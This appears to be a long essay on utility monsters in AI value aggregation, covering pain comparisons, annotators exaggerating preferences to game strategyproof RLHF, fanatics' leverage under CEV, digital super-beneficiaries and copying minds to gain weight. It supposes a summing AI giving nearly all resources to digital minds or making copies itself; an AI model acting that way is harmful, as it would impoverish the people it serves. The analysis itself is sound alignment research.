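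Brain scans so far seem to offer only limited help in comparing people's pain without relying on their ratings. Hoeppli and colleagues' scans detected small differences in the temperature applied to the same person, but people who reported more pain than others did not show more brain activity. Zhang and colleagues did find a relationship, using six datasets with 1,046 people. They estimate that detecting it reliably takes more than 200 participants, which probably explains why the smaller study missed it. Still, their model's predictions correlated with reported sensitivity at only 0.20 to 0.56, so they accounted for between 4% and 31% of the variation. The model was also trained on people's ratings, so its predictions may partly reflect how people use the scale.

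Arbital's account of CEV suggests measuring enjoyment "in neurotransmitters" to find out which pizza someone would like best when their stated preferences are circular. This compares enjoyment within one brain, and scans seem to work much better for that than for comparisons between people.

An older idea is to count just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect, and treat each as one unit of feeling. A wine taster who can distinguish 100 grades between the worst wine and the best would then count ten times as much as someone who can distinguish ten, though the taster may only have had more practice. The ranking of people also seems to depend on where one starts counting. Hoeppli and colleagues sorted participants into groups with low, moderate and high sensitivity to pain. Starting from 43 °C, the low-sensitivity group needed the largest temperature increase before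 they reported more pain. Starting from 49 °C, the high-sensitivity group needed the largest decrease before they found the heat less unpleasant. Sensitive people thus seem to notice smaller changes than others at the bottom of the range but need larger ones at the top.

Taste is a good example of real differences in intensity. Bartoshuk (2000), in *Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals*, describes "supertasters", who taste things unusually intensely. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, she says they live in a "neon" taste world and other people in a "pastel" one. An ordinary rating scale can hide this difference, because the top of the scale is the strongest taste a person can imagine, which is stronger for supertasters. Researchers try to solve this problem with magnitude matching, in which people compare a taste with something unrelated, such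 as the loudness of a sound. If supertasters match the same drink to a louder sound, they probably taste it more strongly.

Magnitude matching assumes that people's hearing does not vary along with their sense of taste. Someone who felt every taste, sound and pain a thousand times as strongly as the rest of us would match a drink to the same sound as everybody else. The method can therefore find a person who is unusually sensitive to one thing, but not a general utility monster. Russell's guess that people's scales rarely differ by very large factors fits all of this evidence, but these methods would probably all have missed a large general difference.

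### Exaggeration

So far we have assumed that people answer honestly, but an AI that maximizes summed utility gives them a reason not to. Suppose eleven people share an office and an AI sets the temperature. Ten want 20 °C and Dana wants 24 °C. If each person's utility falls with the square of the distance from their favourite temperature, the sum is highest at the average of the eleven favourites, about 20.4 °C. If Dana says she wants 64 °C, the average becomes 24 °C, and she could get any other temperature by changing the number she reports.

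If the AI accepts only answers between 16 and 28 °C, Dana can push the average no higher than 20.7 °C, and the other ten can bring it back to 20 °C by each asking for 19.2 °C. All eleven are then lying, and the result is the median of their true wishes.

It could have used the median of the eleven answers from the start, which is 20 °C whether Dana says 24, 64 or a million. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace the general result to Hervé Moulin. If everyone has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction, no group can gain by lying to a median rule.

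Dana can't move the median by exaggerating, because it doesn't depend on how much she cares. But suppose she has an illness that makes every departure from 24 °C a hundred times as bad for her as it would be for a colleague. The sum is then highest at 23.6 °C, while the median is still 20 °C, where the group's total loss is eleven times as large as at 23.6 °C.

#### Strategic annotators

The same conflict has arisen in training AI from human feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined a method that learns from several annotators and tries to maximize their total welfare. They proved that one dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the liar disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers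 that nobody actually cares about.

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* annotators can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the achievable welfare, or a tenth with ten annotators. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

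They get around this by assuming, roughly, that training can adjust each feature of the AI's behavior independently of the others. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature, then takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. An annotator then gains little by lying, and under further assumptions the result approaches the best policy as the number of annotators and the amount of their data grow. As in the office, though, someone who really does care a thousand times as much as the others about a feature moves the median no further than someone who only claims to.

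*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that record which of two answers each person favours but not by how much, so exaggerating a preference has no effect. One such rule picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's choice. Suppose 99 people would each gain 1 from answer A, and one person would gain 1,000 from answer B. This rule picks B only 1% of the time, for an expected total gain of 108. Always choosing B would give 1,000, and even choosing between A and B by coin toss would give about 550 on average.

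There is provably no upper limit to how badly random choice can do when a few people care intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. That pattern did not appear in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, and random choice lost only a limited share of the best possible total on them. This is encouraging, but the strength of people's preferences was inferred from their choices, which reveal little about how much someone cares if they always choose consistently.

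*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that ordinary RLHF can invite lying because it implicitly uses a Borda count. An annotator who loves A and sees B as its main rival can falsely say that B is worse than C, which gives B one fewer win. Wojtowicz and colleagues find conditions under which annotators don't benefit from lying. They treat an AI's behavior as a series of separate choices between two answers, and assume that annotators always pick the answer they prefer and that the training questions resemble those the AI will face later. Lying about B and C then doesn't help A against B. The disagreement is mostly about whether answers compete all at once or two at a time, and in either case an annotator gains nothing by claiming to feel more strongly.

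Checking reports against the facts can sometimes keep people honest without ignoring differences between them. Hao and Duan consider drivers who report congestion to a navigation app and may overstate their confidence to gain influence. Taking the median of the reports would make the drivers honest but give no extra weight to the most accurate one. Hao and Duan's system instead compares the reports with later data from road sensors and adjusts each driver's weight accordingly. They prove that drivers then do best by reporting honestly, and that the system's average disadvantage compared with the best driver shrinks towards zero. Reports of how much somebody wants something can't be checked this way, because no sensor can measure that.

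### Coming to want something more

Even with a perfect lie detector, people could gain by changing what they want and then reporting it truthfully. The guarantees against lying don't prevent this because they take people's preferences as given.

Suppose one of eleven ordinary people in the 100-unit example finds a way, perhaps through drugs or long practice, to triple the utility they get from any amount of the resource. The maximizing division then gives this person 47.4 units and each of the others 5.3. This person's utility rises from 3.0 to 6.9 even by their old utility function, so the change benefits someone who sees no value in the new intensity itself. If all eleven do it, each gets 9.09 units again.

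They are then better off if they have learned to enjoy the resource more, since each of them gets three times as much utility as before. If they have only learned to suffer more without it, they have made themselves worse off and gained nothing. An AI that plans ahead would count this suffering and try to prevent the change. But once someone has made the change, maximizing the sum means rewarding that person with extra units.

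Whether the AI should count intensity that someone has deliberately adopted is similar to a question philosophers have debated about expensive tastes. In a 1981 essay on equality of welfare, Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who sets out to acquire costly tastes in a society that keeps everyone equally well off. Louis then needs more money than other people to be as satisfied as they are, and Dworkin thought it unfair to make them pay for his tastes. In 1989 G. A. Cohen replied that it matters whether a person could have avoided the taste. In his example, Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. If Paul can't help what he loves, he has a claim to assistance that Louis lacks.

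A summing AI would probably give Louis less money, contrary to what Dworkin feared, because Louis now gets less satisfaction from each dollar. It would favor people who learn to get more from each dollar. The same question of responsibility still arises, since in both cases one person's choice leaves others with less. Dworkin's argument suggests ignoring intensity that people take on deliberately. Cohen's allows the AI to count Dana's illness, which she did not choose.

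A utilitarian can object that extra welfare is real wherever it comes from. That seems right, but a utilitarian also has reason to discourage a contest in which people make themselves miserable to win resources from each other. To discourage it, the AI would have to know why a person came to care about something, which is difficult in practice. Someone may take up the cello for love of music, to impress a friend and to get a larger share of the practice rooms, and may not know which reason mattered most. A designer could instead fix everyone's weight on a certain date, much as Hibbard fixes his list of humans. This would end the contest, but it would also ignore the new needs of anyone who later falls ill or has a child.

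### Leverage from wanting others hurt

As Yudkowsky's example of hell showed, the parliamentary version of CEV gives leverage to people who want others hurt. Each person's delegate bargains as if a randomly drawn vote would settle the matter, although no draw takes place. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg illustrates the problem with a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer, and the only offer everyone else's delegates can make is to vote for a lesser punishment themselves.

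Yudkowsky's 2023 concession on Arbital uses the example of a hostile 1% and a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If a fraction *p* of people are hostile, the others would rather get nothing than face the lottery once the harm is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the benefit. For 1%, that threshold is 99 times, so Yudkowsky's figures just exceed it. He attributes the problem to "negative skew", his term for the same resources being able to do much more harm than good.

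The fanatics can demand more than an empty future. If the AI could devise a hell 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery's expected value for an ordinary person would be 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. Their delegate would therefore accept any certain punishment less bad than that. Cederborg argues that there is no limit to how terrible this lesser punishment can be, provided that a clever enough AI can think of something far worse.

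A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggests that the same thing could happen with much smaller numbers. In the reviewer's example, five people, one of them a sadist, are choosing between cake and spanking. By the formula above, the sadist could take all the cake if a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good.

A plain sum resists Yudkowsky's 1% of fanatics much better than bargaining from a lottery does. Each victim loses 101 units in going from heaven to hell, and there are 99 victims for every fanatic, so the sum favors hell only if each fanatic gains more than 9,999 units. The fanatics' power to harm others helps them when people bargain from a lottery, but under a sum only their capacity to gain does.

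Dropping the imaginary lottery would take away the fanatics' leverage, but Cederborg points out that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He instead proposes a rule that would stop the fanatics from threatening a particular person, say Steve. The AI should ignore any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it.

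The rule's effect depends on which preferences count as "about" Steve. A victim's wish to see Steve in prison for robbery clearly counts, and Steve would presumably veto it. A neighbour's wish to own the house Steve lives in might not count, even though Steve would lose his home. If Steve can't veto wishes like the neighbour's, he also can't veto those of an ordinary utility monster, who has nothing against him and only wants what he has.

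## Digital minds that gain more welfare from each resource

The measured differences in feeling between people are far too small for any one person's welfare to dominate humanity's. Minds that run on computers might differ from us by much more. Shulman and Bostrom argue that, once the technology is mature, the same resources could produce vastly more welfare in digital minds than in humans. They consider the term "utility monster" pejorative and instead use *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

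A super-beneficiary isn't always a utility monster. A mind that is fully content with a little electricity uses resources very efficiently, but it gains nothing from more, so an AI that maximizes summed utility would give it that amount and spend the rest elsewhere. A mind would receive nearly all resources only if it also kept gaining welfare as its share grew.

Greater welfare is different from greater moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a *super-patient*. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who would weight an interest, such as avoiding a certain amount of suffering, by the status of whoever has it. Suppose a drug can relieve ten units of pain either in a human or in a being with five times the status. Both options add the same amount to a plain sum of welfare, but under Kagan's weighting, treating the second being counts five times as much.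 If that being instead had ordinary status and the drug relieved 50 units of its pain, treating it would also add more to the plain sum. Some philosophers think nothing can exceed the full moral status that humans have, so Shulman and Bostrom rest their case mainly on welfare.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine routes to superhuman welfare. One is rapid reproduction, which increases the number of minds. The other eight concern the individual mind, and most of them raise welfare only under some theories of what welfare is.

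| Route | How the mind would differ from a human | Theories of welfare on which it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | Needs fewer resources for a year of life | Nearly all |
| Subjective speed | Has more experience in each calendar year | Mainly those that value experience |
| Hedonic skew | Spends more time in pleasant states | Those that value pleasure |
| Hedonic range | Has pleasures more intense than any human's | Those that value pleasure |
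| Inexpensive preferences | Has wishes that are very easy to satisfy | Preference satisfaction |
| Preference strength | Has wishes stronger than any human's | Preference satisfaction |
| Objective goods | Has more knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue | Lists of objective goods |
| Mind scale | Is much larger or smaller than a human mind | Any on which welfare varies with a mind's size |

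### Cheaper and faster lives

A digital mind would not need food, housing or medicine, and Shulman and Bostrom expect its upkeep to fall far below a human's as hardware gets cheaper. In their illustration, the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

That figure is hypothetical. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, argues that the paper gives hardly any evidence that digital minds would cost less to sustain. One estimate in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is that a digital mind would need about as much computation as a human brain, or some 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about that many and draws up to 700 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts, but someone in a rich country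 uses several thousand once heating, travel and manufacturing are included. If 10^15 operations per second are enough, a digital mind may already use less power than a person with a rich lifestyle, though not less than a human body alone.

Digital minds could gain even more welfare by running faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than ours. At 1,000 times our speed, a mind would live 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. If each were as good as a year of human life, the mind would add as much welfare to the sum that year as 1,000 people.

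Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's argument that doubling a digital mind's speed at first takes close to double the hardware, so running it 1,000 times faster takes roughly 1,000 times as much hardware. By their energy figure, the energy needed to run this faster mind for a year would sustain about 8.3 people (1,000/120) for the same year. If forced to choose, an AI that maximizes summed utility would run the mind and let the eight people die, because the mind would experience 1,000 years of life in that year and the people would experience about eight in total.

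The fast mind's advantage comes entirely from using less energy per subjective year than a human does. If it used twice as much, living 1,000 subjective years would take the energy that 2,000 people use in a year, and total welfare would be higher if that energy went to the people.

Speed can keep returns from diminishing, because a mind that doubles its hardware can experience nearly twice as many years in the same time. Take the ten people from the 100-unit example, each with utility √x, and add a digital mind that runs at our pace on one unit and has utility *x*. The mind gains exactly as much from its first unit as a person does. But the sum is largest when the mind gets 97.5 units and each person gets 0.25. With 1,000 units to divide, each person still gets 0.25, and the mind runs at almost 1,000 times our speed. The mind gets nearly everything without feeling anything more strongly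 than we do, at least until the technology reaches its limits and further speed requires much more hardware.

#### Do subjective years count?

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, doubts that the felt length of an experience matters in itself. On one theory, an event feels longer when someone has more conscious thoughts during it. But thinking faster relative to the outside world doesn't seem to make a toothache worse. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more of them. More frames might leave less painless time between them, but then the pain is worse because it fills more clock time. In a summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen puts the chance that animals' rates of experience differ in morally relevant ways at 10–30%, and recommends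 giving fast digital minds significantly less weight.

In an online exchange with Mogensen, a reader imagined two identical brains going through the same events, one twice as fast as the other. The reader thought any plausible theory should give the two experiences the same value. Mogensen replied that the paper rebuts one argument for this judgment, that the computation is the same however long it takes, but doesn't show that the judgment is false. The same reader thought speed would matter much less if welfare consists of satisfied preferences. Someone who wants to marry and have children doesn't get more of what they want by having twice as much experience along the way.

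The example of the two brains seems persuasive, partly because measuring pleasure by clock time has a strange consequence. A mind slowed to a hundredth of our pace would get a full year's welfare from about a hundredth of the hardware, so a summing AI would fill its computers with extremely slow minds. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft*, imagines AI persons who save money by running their children or duplicates this slowly, and asks whether these would deserve a hundredth of the public resources. Measured by clock time, they would gain more welfare from each resource than faster minds. Mogensen doesn't argue for measuring by clock time either, and takes seriously the possibility that neither kind of duration is fundamental.

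### More pleasure in each moment

Human pleasure evolved to get us to eat, mate and avoid danger, and it is usually brief. Appetite limits how much we can enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other pleasures. A digital mind without these limits could spend nearly all its time in states that we reach only briefly. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. The argument seems fairly secure if digital minds can feel pleasure at all, but the gain is limited. If a person's average moment is a tenth as pleasant as their best, a mind that is always at that best gets ten times as much pleasure in the same time.

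*Questions about and Objections* raises the worry that a mind that never tires of anything could get stuck repeating one experience. Such a life might still be wonderful if only pleasure makes a life good, as hedonists think, but it would be a poor one if a good life needs a balance of different goods.

#### The evolutionary argument

Hedonic range, meaning pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce, is more speculative. Shulman and Bostrom support it with an evolutionary argument. If the intensity of a feeling corresponds to how strongly it drives behavior, evolution should match that intensity to the effect on reproduction. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution would therefore tend to favor making the worst pains stronger, second for second, than the best pleasures. Someone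 engineering a mind from scratch could avoid this asymmetry and make its pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are awful.

Shulman (2012) argued in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that hardware built for the purpose should be able to produce as much pleasure as pain per unit of energy. When a commenter objected that stimulating a nerve easily causes horrific pain while pleasure is hard to induce, Shulman answered that evolution wired animals this way and that artificial minds need not be wired the same way.

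The argument supports only the possibility of pleasures as intense as our worst pain. If that pain is 20 times as intense as our best pleasure, these pleasures would be 20 times as intense as ours, which is still far too little to outweigh humanity's welfare.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding accepts that an animal loses more from one death than it gains from one mating, but he questions the inference drawn from this. Animals may look for food and mates to relieve a craving rather than to reach a positive state. If so, we can't infer from the strength of pain how high pleasure could go. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. Vinding also expects that competition could keep intense suffering useful in future minds, regardless of what a kind designer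 might do.

#### Whether intensity has a ceiling

Simon Knutsson likewise defends the idea that no experience is better than one without any disturbance. This view would rule out superhuman bliss, but not a utility monster that gains welfare by being relieved of terrible pain.

A different kind of ceiling would apply to pain as well. *Questions about and Objections* suggests that the most intense pleasure or pain may be equally intense in every conscious mind, because one promising way of comparing minds has this result. In the comments on the post, its author conceded that the simple version probably fails, since people may differ in how their worst pain compares with their best pleasure. A commenter also described how intensities could differ. If the neurons that cause pain in a digital copy of a human brain were made more and more sensitive, the same injury should hurt more at each step,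 though it isn't clear that anything determines *how much* more.

Shulman and Bostrom think that even if all minds have the same maximum intensity of experience, a larger mind could contain more experience at that intensity. This is hard to assess without units. Knutsson (2017) asks whether it takes more energy to produce a unit of fear or a unit of pride, and says that units of pleasure and pain are just as unclear. *Why the Intrinsic Value of Hedonic Sensations Is Not Quantifiable* argues that intensity can't be put on a numerical scale at all. A first pain may feel the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, even though the first and third clearly feel different. A scale that gave the same number to pains that feel the same would have to give all three the same number. If so, "1,000 times as intense" would mean nothing, but a mind could still gain from living longer or faster,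 because durations don't have this problem.

*Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* finds no good measures for comparing the intensity of experiences even between animal species, and digital minds could be much less like us than other mammals are.

### Easy wishes, strong wishes and other goods

If welfare consists of getting what one wants, the simplest super-beneficiary is a mind that wants very little. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist and one that wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once. Engineers could almost certainly build such a mind, and it might not need to be conscious.

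It is doubtful whether such wishes matter. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable ones, like an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a designer could give a mind ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and then satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

But a mind that is easy to satisfy soon stops benefiting from more resources. Suppose the first thousandth of a unit gives it a utility of 1,000 and anything more gives it nothing. In the 100-unit example, the AI gives the mind that thousandth and divides the other 99.999 units among the ten people. Such minds endanger people only when there are an enormous number of them.

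Superhumanly strong preferences would be more dangerous, but this route is the least secure of the eight because it depends on some way of comparing the strength of preferences between individuals. Shulman and Bostrom object to giving every agent an equal say, partly because a thermostat would then count as much as a complex mind. That is a good reason to count a person more than a thermostat, but it doesn't show that anything could want something a thousand times as much as a person does. *Questions about and Objections* similarly objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little argument for stronger-than-human preferences.

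Digital minds could also have superhuman amounts of the goods that objective list theories count as part of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that maintain more and deeper friendships than we can, or that start life with perfect moral motivation and never do wrong. On one account, the best achievements come from plans with many layers of sub-plans, and a digital mind could pursue far more elaborate plans without losing interest.

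Such minds could plausibly do better than us at each of these things. It is harder to conclude that they would gain 1,000 times as much welfare, because lists of goods seldom include a way to weigh one good against another. A mind that devotes itself entirely to mathematics may also have few friends, and if a good life needs balance, extra theorems might add little to its welfare.

### Larger and smaller minds

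Shulman and Bostrom's last route depends on the size of a mind rather than on special feelings or wishes. A digital mind could be as small as an insect's or have more computing power than today's whole human population, and they think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most welfare from a given amount of resources.

Suppose a mind that costs *s* times as much as a human-sized digital mind has *s*^*p* times the welfare. A budget that buys 1,000 human-sized minds then produces a total welfare of 1,000. If *p* is 0.5, the same money buys 100,000 minds a hundredth of the size, each with a welfare of 0.1, for a total of 10,000. Even smaller minds would produce a higher total. If *p* is 1.5, spending the whole budget on one giant mind produces the most welfare, about 31,600. If *p* is 1, size makes no difference, so human size is never uniquely best under this rule.

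A more complex rule could favor a size in the middle. For example, if every mind needs some minimum of hardware before it feels anything, minds below that minimum would waste resources. This makes an intermediate best size less surprising than Shulman and Bostrom suggest, but it would still be a coincidence if the best size for a digital mind matched the human brain. They add that the human brain's structure is unlikely to be the most efficient, whatever the best size. Much of our cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

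The argument makes some kind of super-beneficiary likely, but not necessarily a giant one. An AI that maximizes summed welfare would put all its resources into one mind only if a mind's welfare grew faster than the resources it used. If welfare grew more slowly, the AI would build many tiny minds, none of which would have much of a claim by itself.

### Whether machines will have welfare, and how much

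None of this matters if machines have no welfare, and today's AI systems may well have none. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers them candidates for moral concern only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet the requirements in some non-obvious way. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that even a conscious being would have no moral status if it had no capacity for pleasure or displeasure, though David Chalmers disagrees.

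A summing AI might give resources to a machine before knowing whether it feels anything. Suppose the AI assigns a 10% chance that the machine has utility 1,000√x and a 90% chance that it feels nothing. The machine's expected utility is 100√x, so it gets 99.9 of the 100 units and each of the ten people gets 0.01. There is a 90% chance that this ruins the people without benefiting the machine.

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers who study digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly human capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible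 in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. The median estimate of the chance that a computer could have welfare without any experience was 10%.

Caviola and Saad then asked all respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a million humans within two years of the first one's creation, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. Some respondents expected far slower growth, which raised the average time to reach the capacity of a billion humans to 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

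Few respondents expected individual super-beneficiaries to contribute much. When asked what share of digital welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times human capacity ten years after the first digital mind, they most often said 0%, with a median of 7.5% and a mean of 23.1%. Some sceptics doubted the technology would arrive so soon, or saw no commercial reason to build such minds when many simpler ones would be more useful. Others thought welfare might not grow in proportion to computing power, or found the comparison with humans meaningless. Those who expected a larger share pointed to faster hardware and to utilitarians who might create super-beneficiaries on purpose.

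The wide spread makes sense, because even a few such minds would hold much of the total capacity for welfare. If one digital mind in a thousand had 1,000 times human capacity and the rest had the same capacity as humans, that one mind would account for about half the total.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. But they cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the US public gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, the same year their own respondents gave.

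Shiller forecasts the number of digital minds, not their welfare, and estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems as digital minds if they have traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they feel anything. Some of the analyses also weight these systems by "mindedness". Each system gets 1 to 3 points on each of five traits, and its weight is proportional to the square of its total. The highest possible score therefore counts only nine times as much as the lowest, so this scale could not represent a utility monster even if one existed.

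*Questions about and Objections* also argues that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish between one mind outweighing a human and many minds doing so collectively, an objection to which the forecasts lend weight. A summing AI treats the two cases alike. If a trillion digital minds, each with exactly our utility function, shared resources with eight billion people, maximizing the sum would give everyone an equal share and leave humanity with 0.8% of the total. Nozick's example loses much of its force here, since none of these minds gets more than any person does.

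## Making copies of oneself to gain weight

Digital minds could outweigh humanity through numbers alone, so anyone who could copy their mind could gain weight in summed utility without feeling anything more strongly. Hibbard's limits on scores and the parliament's 100 points don't prevent this, because copying adds people. Giving less weight to the gains of the well-off doesn't prevent it either, since no single copy has to be well off.

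### Dr. Evil's trillion uploads

In June 2010, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, the programmer Wei Dai published a very short story about cheating CEV. In the story, set in 2045, Dr. Evil is racing the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky developed CEV, to build the first superintelligent machine. The institute is about to win, and in a week its AI will start extrapolating humanity's volition.

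Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run it as a program, called an upload, but his uploads run too slowly for him to catch up. He realizes he may only need to store them. CEV gives every human equal weight, and he reasons that an upload is surely human, so a trillion uploads of himself would leave everyone else with less than 1% of the total weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uncompressed uploads, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. Because the AI might count identical copies as a single person, he gives each copy a different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have nearly everything in common, so the compressed archive just fits in his storage.

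Dai's figure is right, since eight billion people would have about 0.8% of the weight if a trillion copies were also counted. CEV's requirement of strong agreement gave humanity some protection against a lone utility monster, but here it favors Dr. Evil, because over 99% of those counted want nearly the same things.

Some readers of the story objected that if every copy wants to rule the world personally, their trillion wishes conflict, and the more coherent wishes of the other 0.8% might outweigh them. But the copies' wishes don't conflict if they would be happy for any Dr. Evil to rule, or if they want the world destroyed. Other readers hoped that a wiser Dr. Evil would stop being evil, which is possible but seems unwise to rely on.

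### What a copier gains

Suppose eleven ordinary people with utility √x share the 100 units, and one of them, Greta, makes 99 copies of herself. Maximizing the sum now gives 0.91 units to each of the 110 people, since they all have the same utility function. Greta and her copies together get 90.9, the same share that the being with utility 10√x received. In general, *n* copies who share *x* units equally have a total utility of *n*√(*x*/*n*), or √*n* × √*x*, so a hundred copies add as much to the sum as one being who feels everything ten times as strongly would add from the same *x* units.

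Greta's own share has fallen from 9.09 units to 0.91, the same as everybody else's. Copying benefits her only if she cares about her copies, if they hand their shares back, or if they can merge into one person again. In *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky 2008), three people argue over how to divide a pie they find in a forest, and one of them, Zaire, claims half. A reader asked why Zaire doesn't split in two, let each copy collect a quarter of the pie, and then merge. If Greta could merge with her copies, she would end up with 90.9 units and a utility of 9.5, instead of the 3.0 she had before copying herself.

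Dr. Evil can make as many copies of himself as he likes without having to merge with anyone or divide the prize, because a single decision about who rules the world satisfies them all. Copying is therefore most tempting to people who want to control a shared outcome.

A summing AI would allow Greta's copying, because it raises total utility from 33.2 to 104.9. If making copies took no resources, the AI would favor making more, and might make them itself.

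### The race to copy first

If Dr. Evil has a trillion copies and nobody else has any, a second trillion raises his share only from 99.2% to 99.6%. But if a rival also has a trillion, the second trillion raises Dr. Evil's share from about half to two thirds, and the rival then has the same reason to make more.

Such a race can use up most of the prize. Suppose each copier's share of the prize equals their share of the copies, and each goes on copying until one more copy would use more resources than it brings in. With *k* equally matched copiers, the resources used are worth (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize. Two copiers use up half its value, and ten use up 90%. The copiers all end up with equal shares, as they would have if none of them had copied, while those who lacked the resources to take part have almost nothing. Even people who dislike copying would have to copy themselves to protect their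 share.

Copying would also strain public budgets. Shulman and Bostrom note that software could reproduce fast enough to match centuries of human population growth in a fraction of one lifetime, and they worry about what this would do to a basic income paid equally to everyone. A fund that pays eight billion people $10,000 a year could pay only about $79 each after a trillion copies joined, which might sustain a digital mind but not a human.

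Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters". They are a problem for theories of individual rights much as utility monsters are for theories that maximize a sum, because rights require stable, countable persons. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from the article, a rich robot makes a million duplicates just before an election, or the day before a census. Making the duplicates wait seven years to vote, as many immigrants must, would only postpone the problem. Even if each AI person could divide only once a year, the population could grow a thousandfold in a decade.

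A person could gain weight by copying themselves without intending to cheat. One of Dai's readers imagined a scientist who splits into a trillion branches, each testing a different hypothesis, and merges them when one finds the answer. If the AI counted people before the branches merged, the scientist would get 99% of the weight.

### Rules for counting minds

Dai's readers proposed several ways to close the loophole. Most of them would stop Dr. Evil, but at somebody else's expense.

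One proposal was to count very similar minds as one, so that all the Dr. Evils together have about as much weight as one person. But ordinary people also resemble each other. Suppose that 60 people in a town of 100 think almost alike, while the other 40 are all quite different. If the 60 count as one, the majority has only 1/41 of the weight, or 2.4%. A designer could set the threshold so high that no two people alive today count as similar, but then Dr. Evil would vary his copies until they didn't count as similar either. That would at least limit their number, because his compression works only on nearly identical copies, and without it he has room for a few hundred.

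Weighting minds by how long they run gives the archived copies no weight, because they aren't running. A related proposal was to weight people by their hours of distinct experience. If Dr. Evil gives each copy one minute of its own, a trillion copies have about 1.9 million years of distinct experience in total. Eight billion people with an average age of 30 have 240 billion years, so his share is about 0.0008%. But this proposal gives an 80-year-old four times the weight of a 20-year-old, and a newborn almost none. And if Dr. Evil gets the hardware to run all his copies at our speed, each living a different life, they will overtake humanity's total in about three months, or sooner if they run faster. Time-based weights move the advantage from people with storage to people with computing power, which is probably an improvement, since running a mind costs more than storing one.

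A simpler idea is to fix the list of people at a date before anyone could copy themselves, such as the year 2000. Hibbard's list closes too late to prevent copying, because Dr. Evil could add his copies the week before the AI starts. Dai replied that any date favours the groups that had grown most by then. Suppose two peoples were equally numerous in 1900, and one tripled by 2000 while the other stayed the same size. The first gets 75% of the weight if the list is fixed in 2000, but 50% if it is fixed in 1900. Dai asked why that population growth is legitimate and Dr. Evil's copying isn't, and how far back the date would have to be to be fair to everyone.

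One answer to the first half of Dai's question is that children grow up to disagree with their parents, and few people have them in order to outvote the neighbours. An arbitrary cutoff date can also stop people from making copies to gain weight, if nobody knew about it in time to exploit it. But it also excludes people born later and digital minds created later for other reasons, and excluding them becomes harder to defend the longer the AI is in charge.

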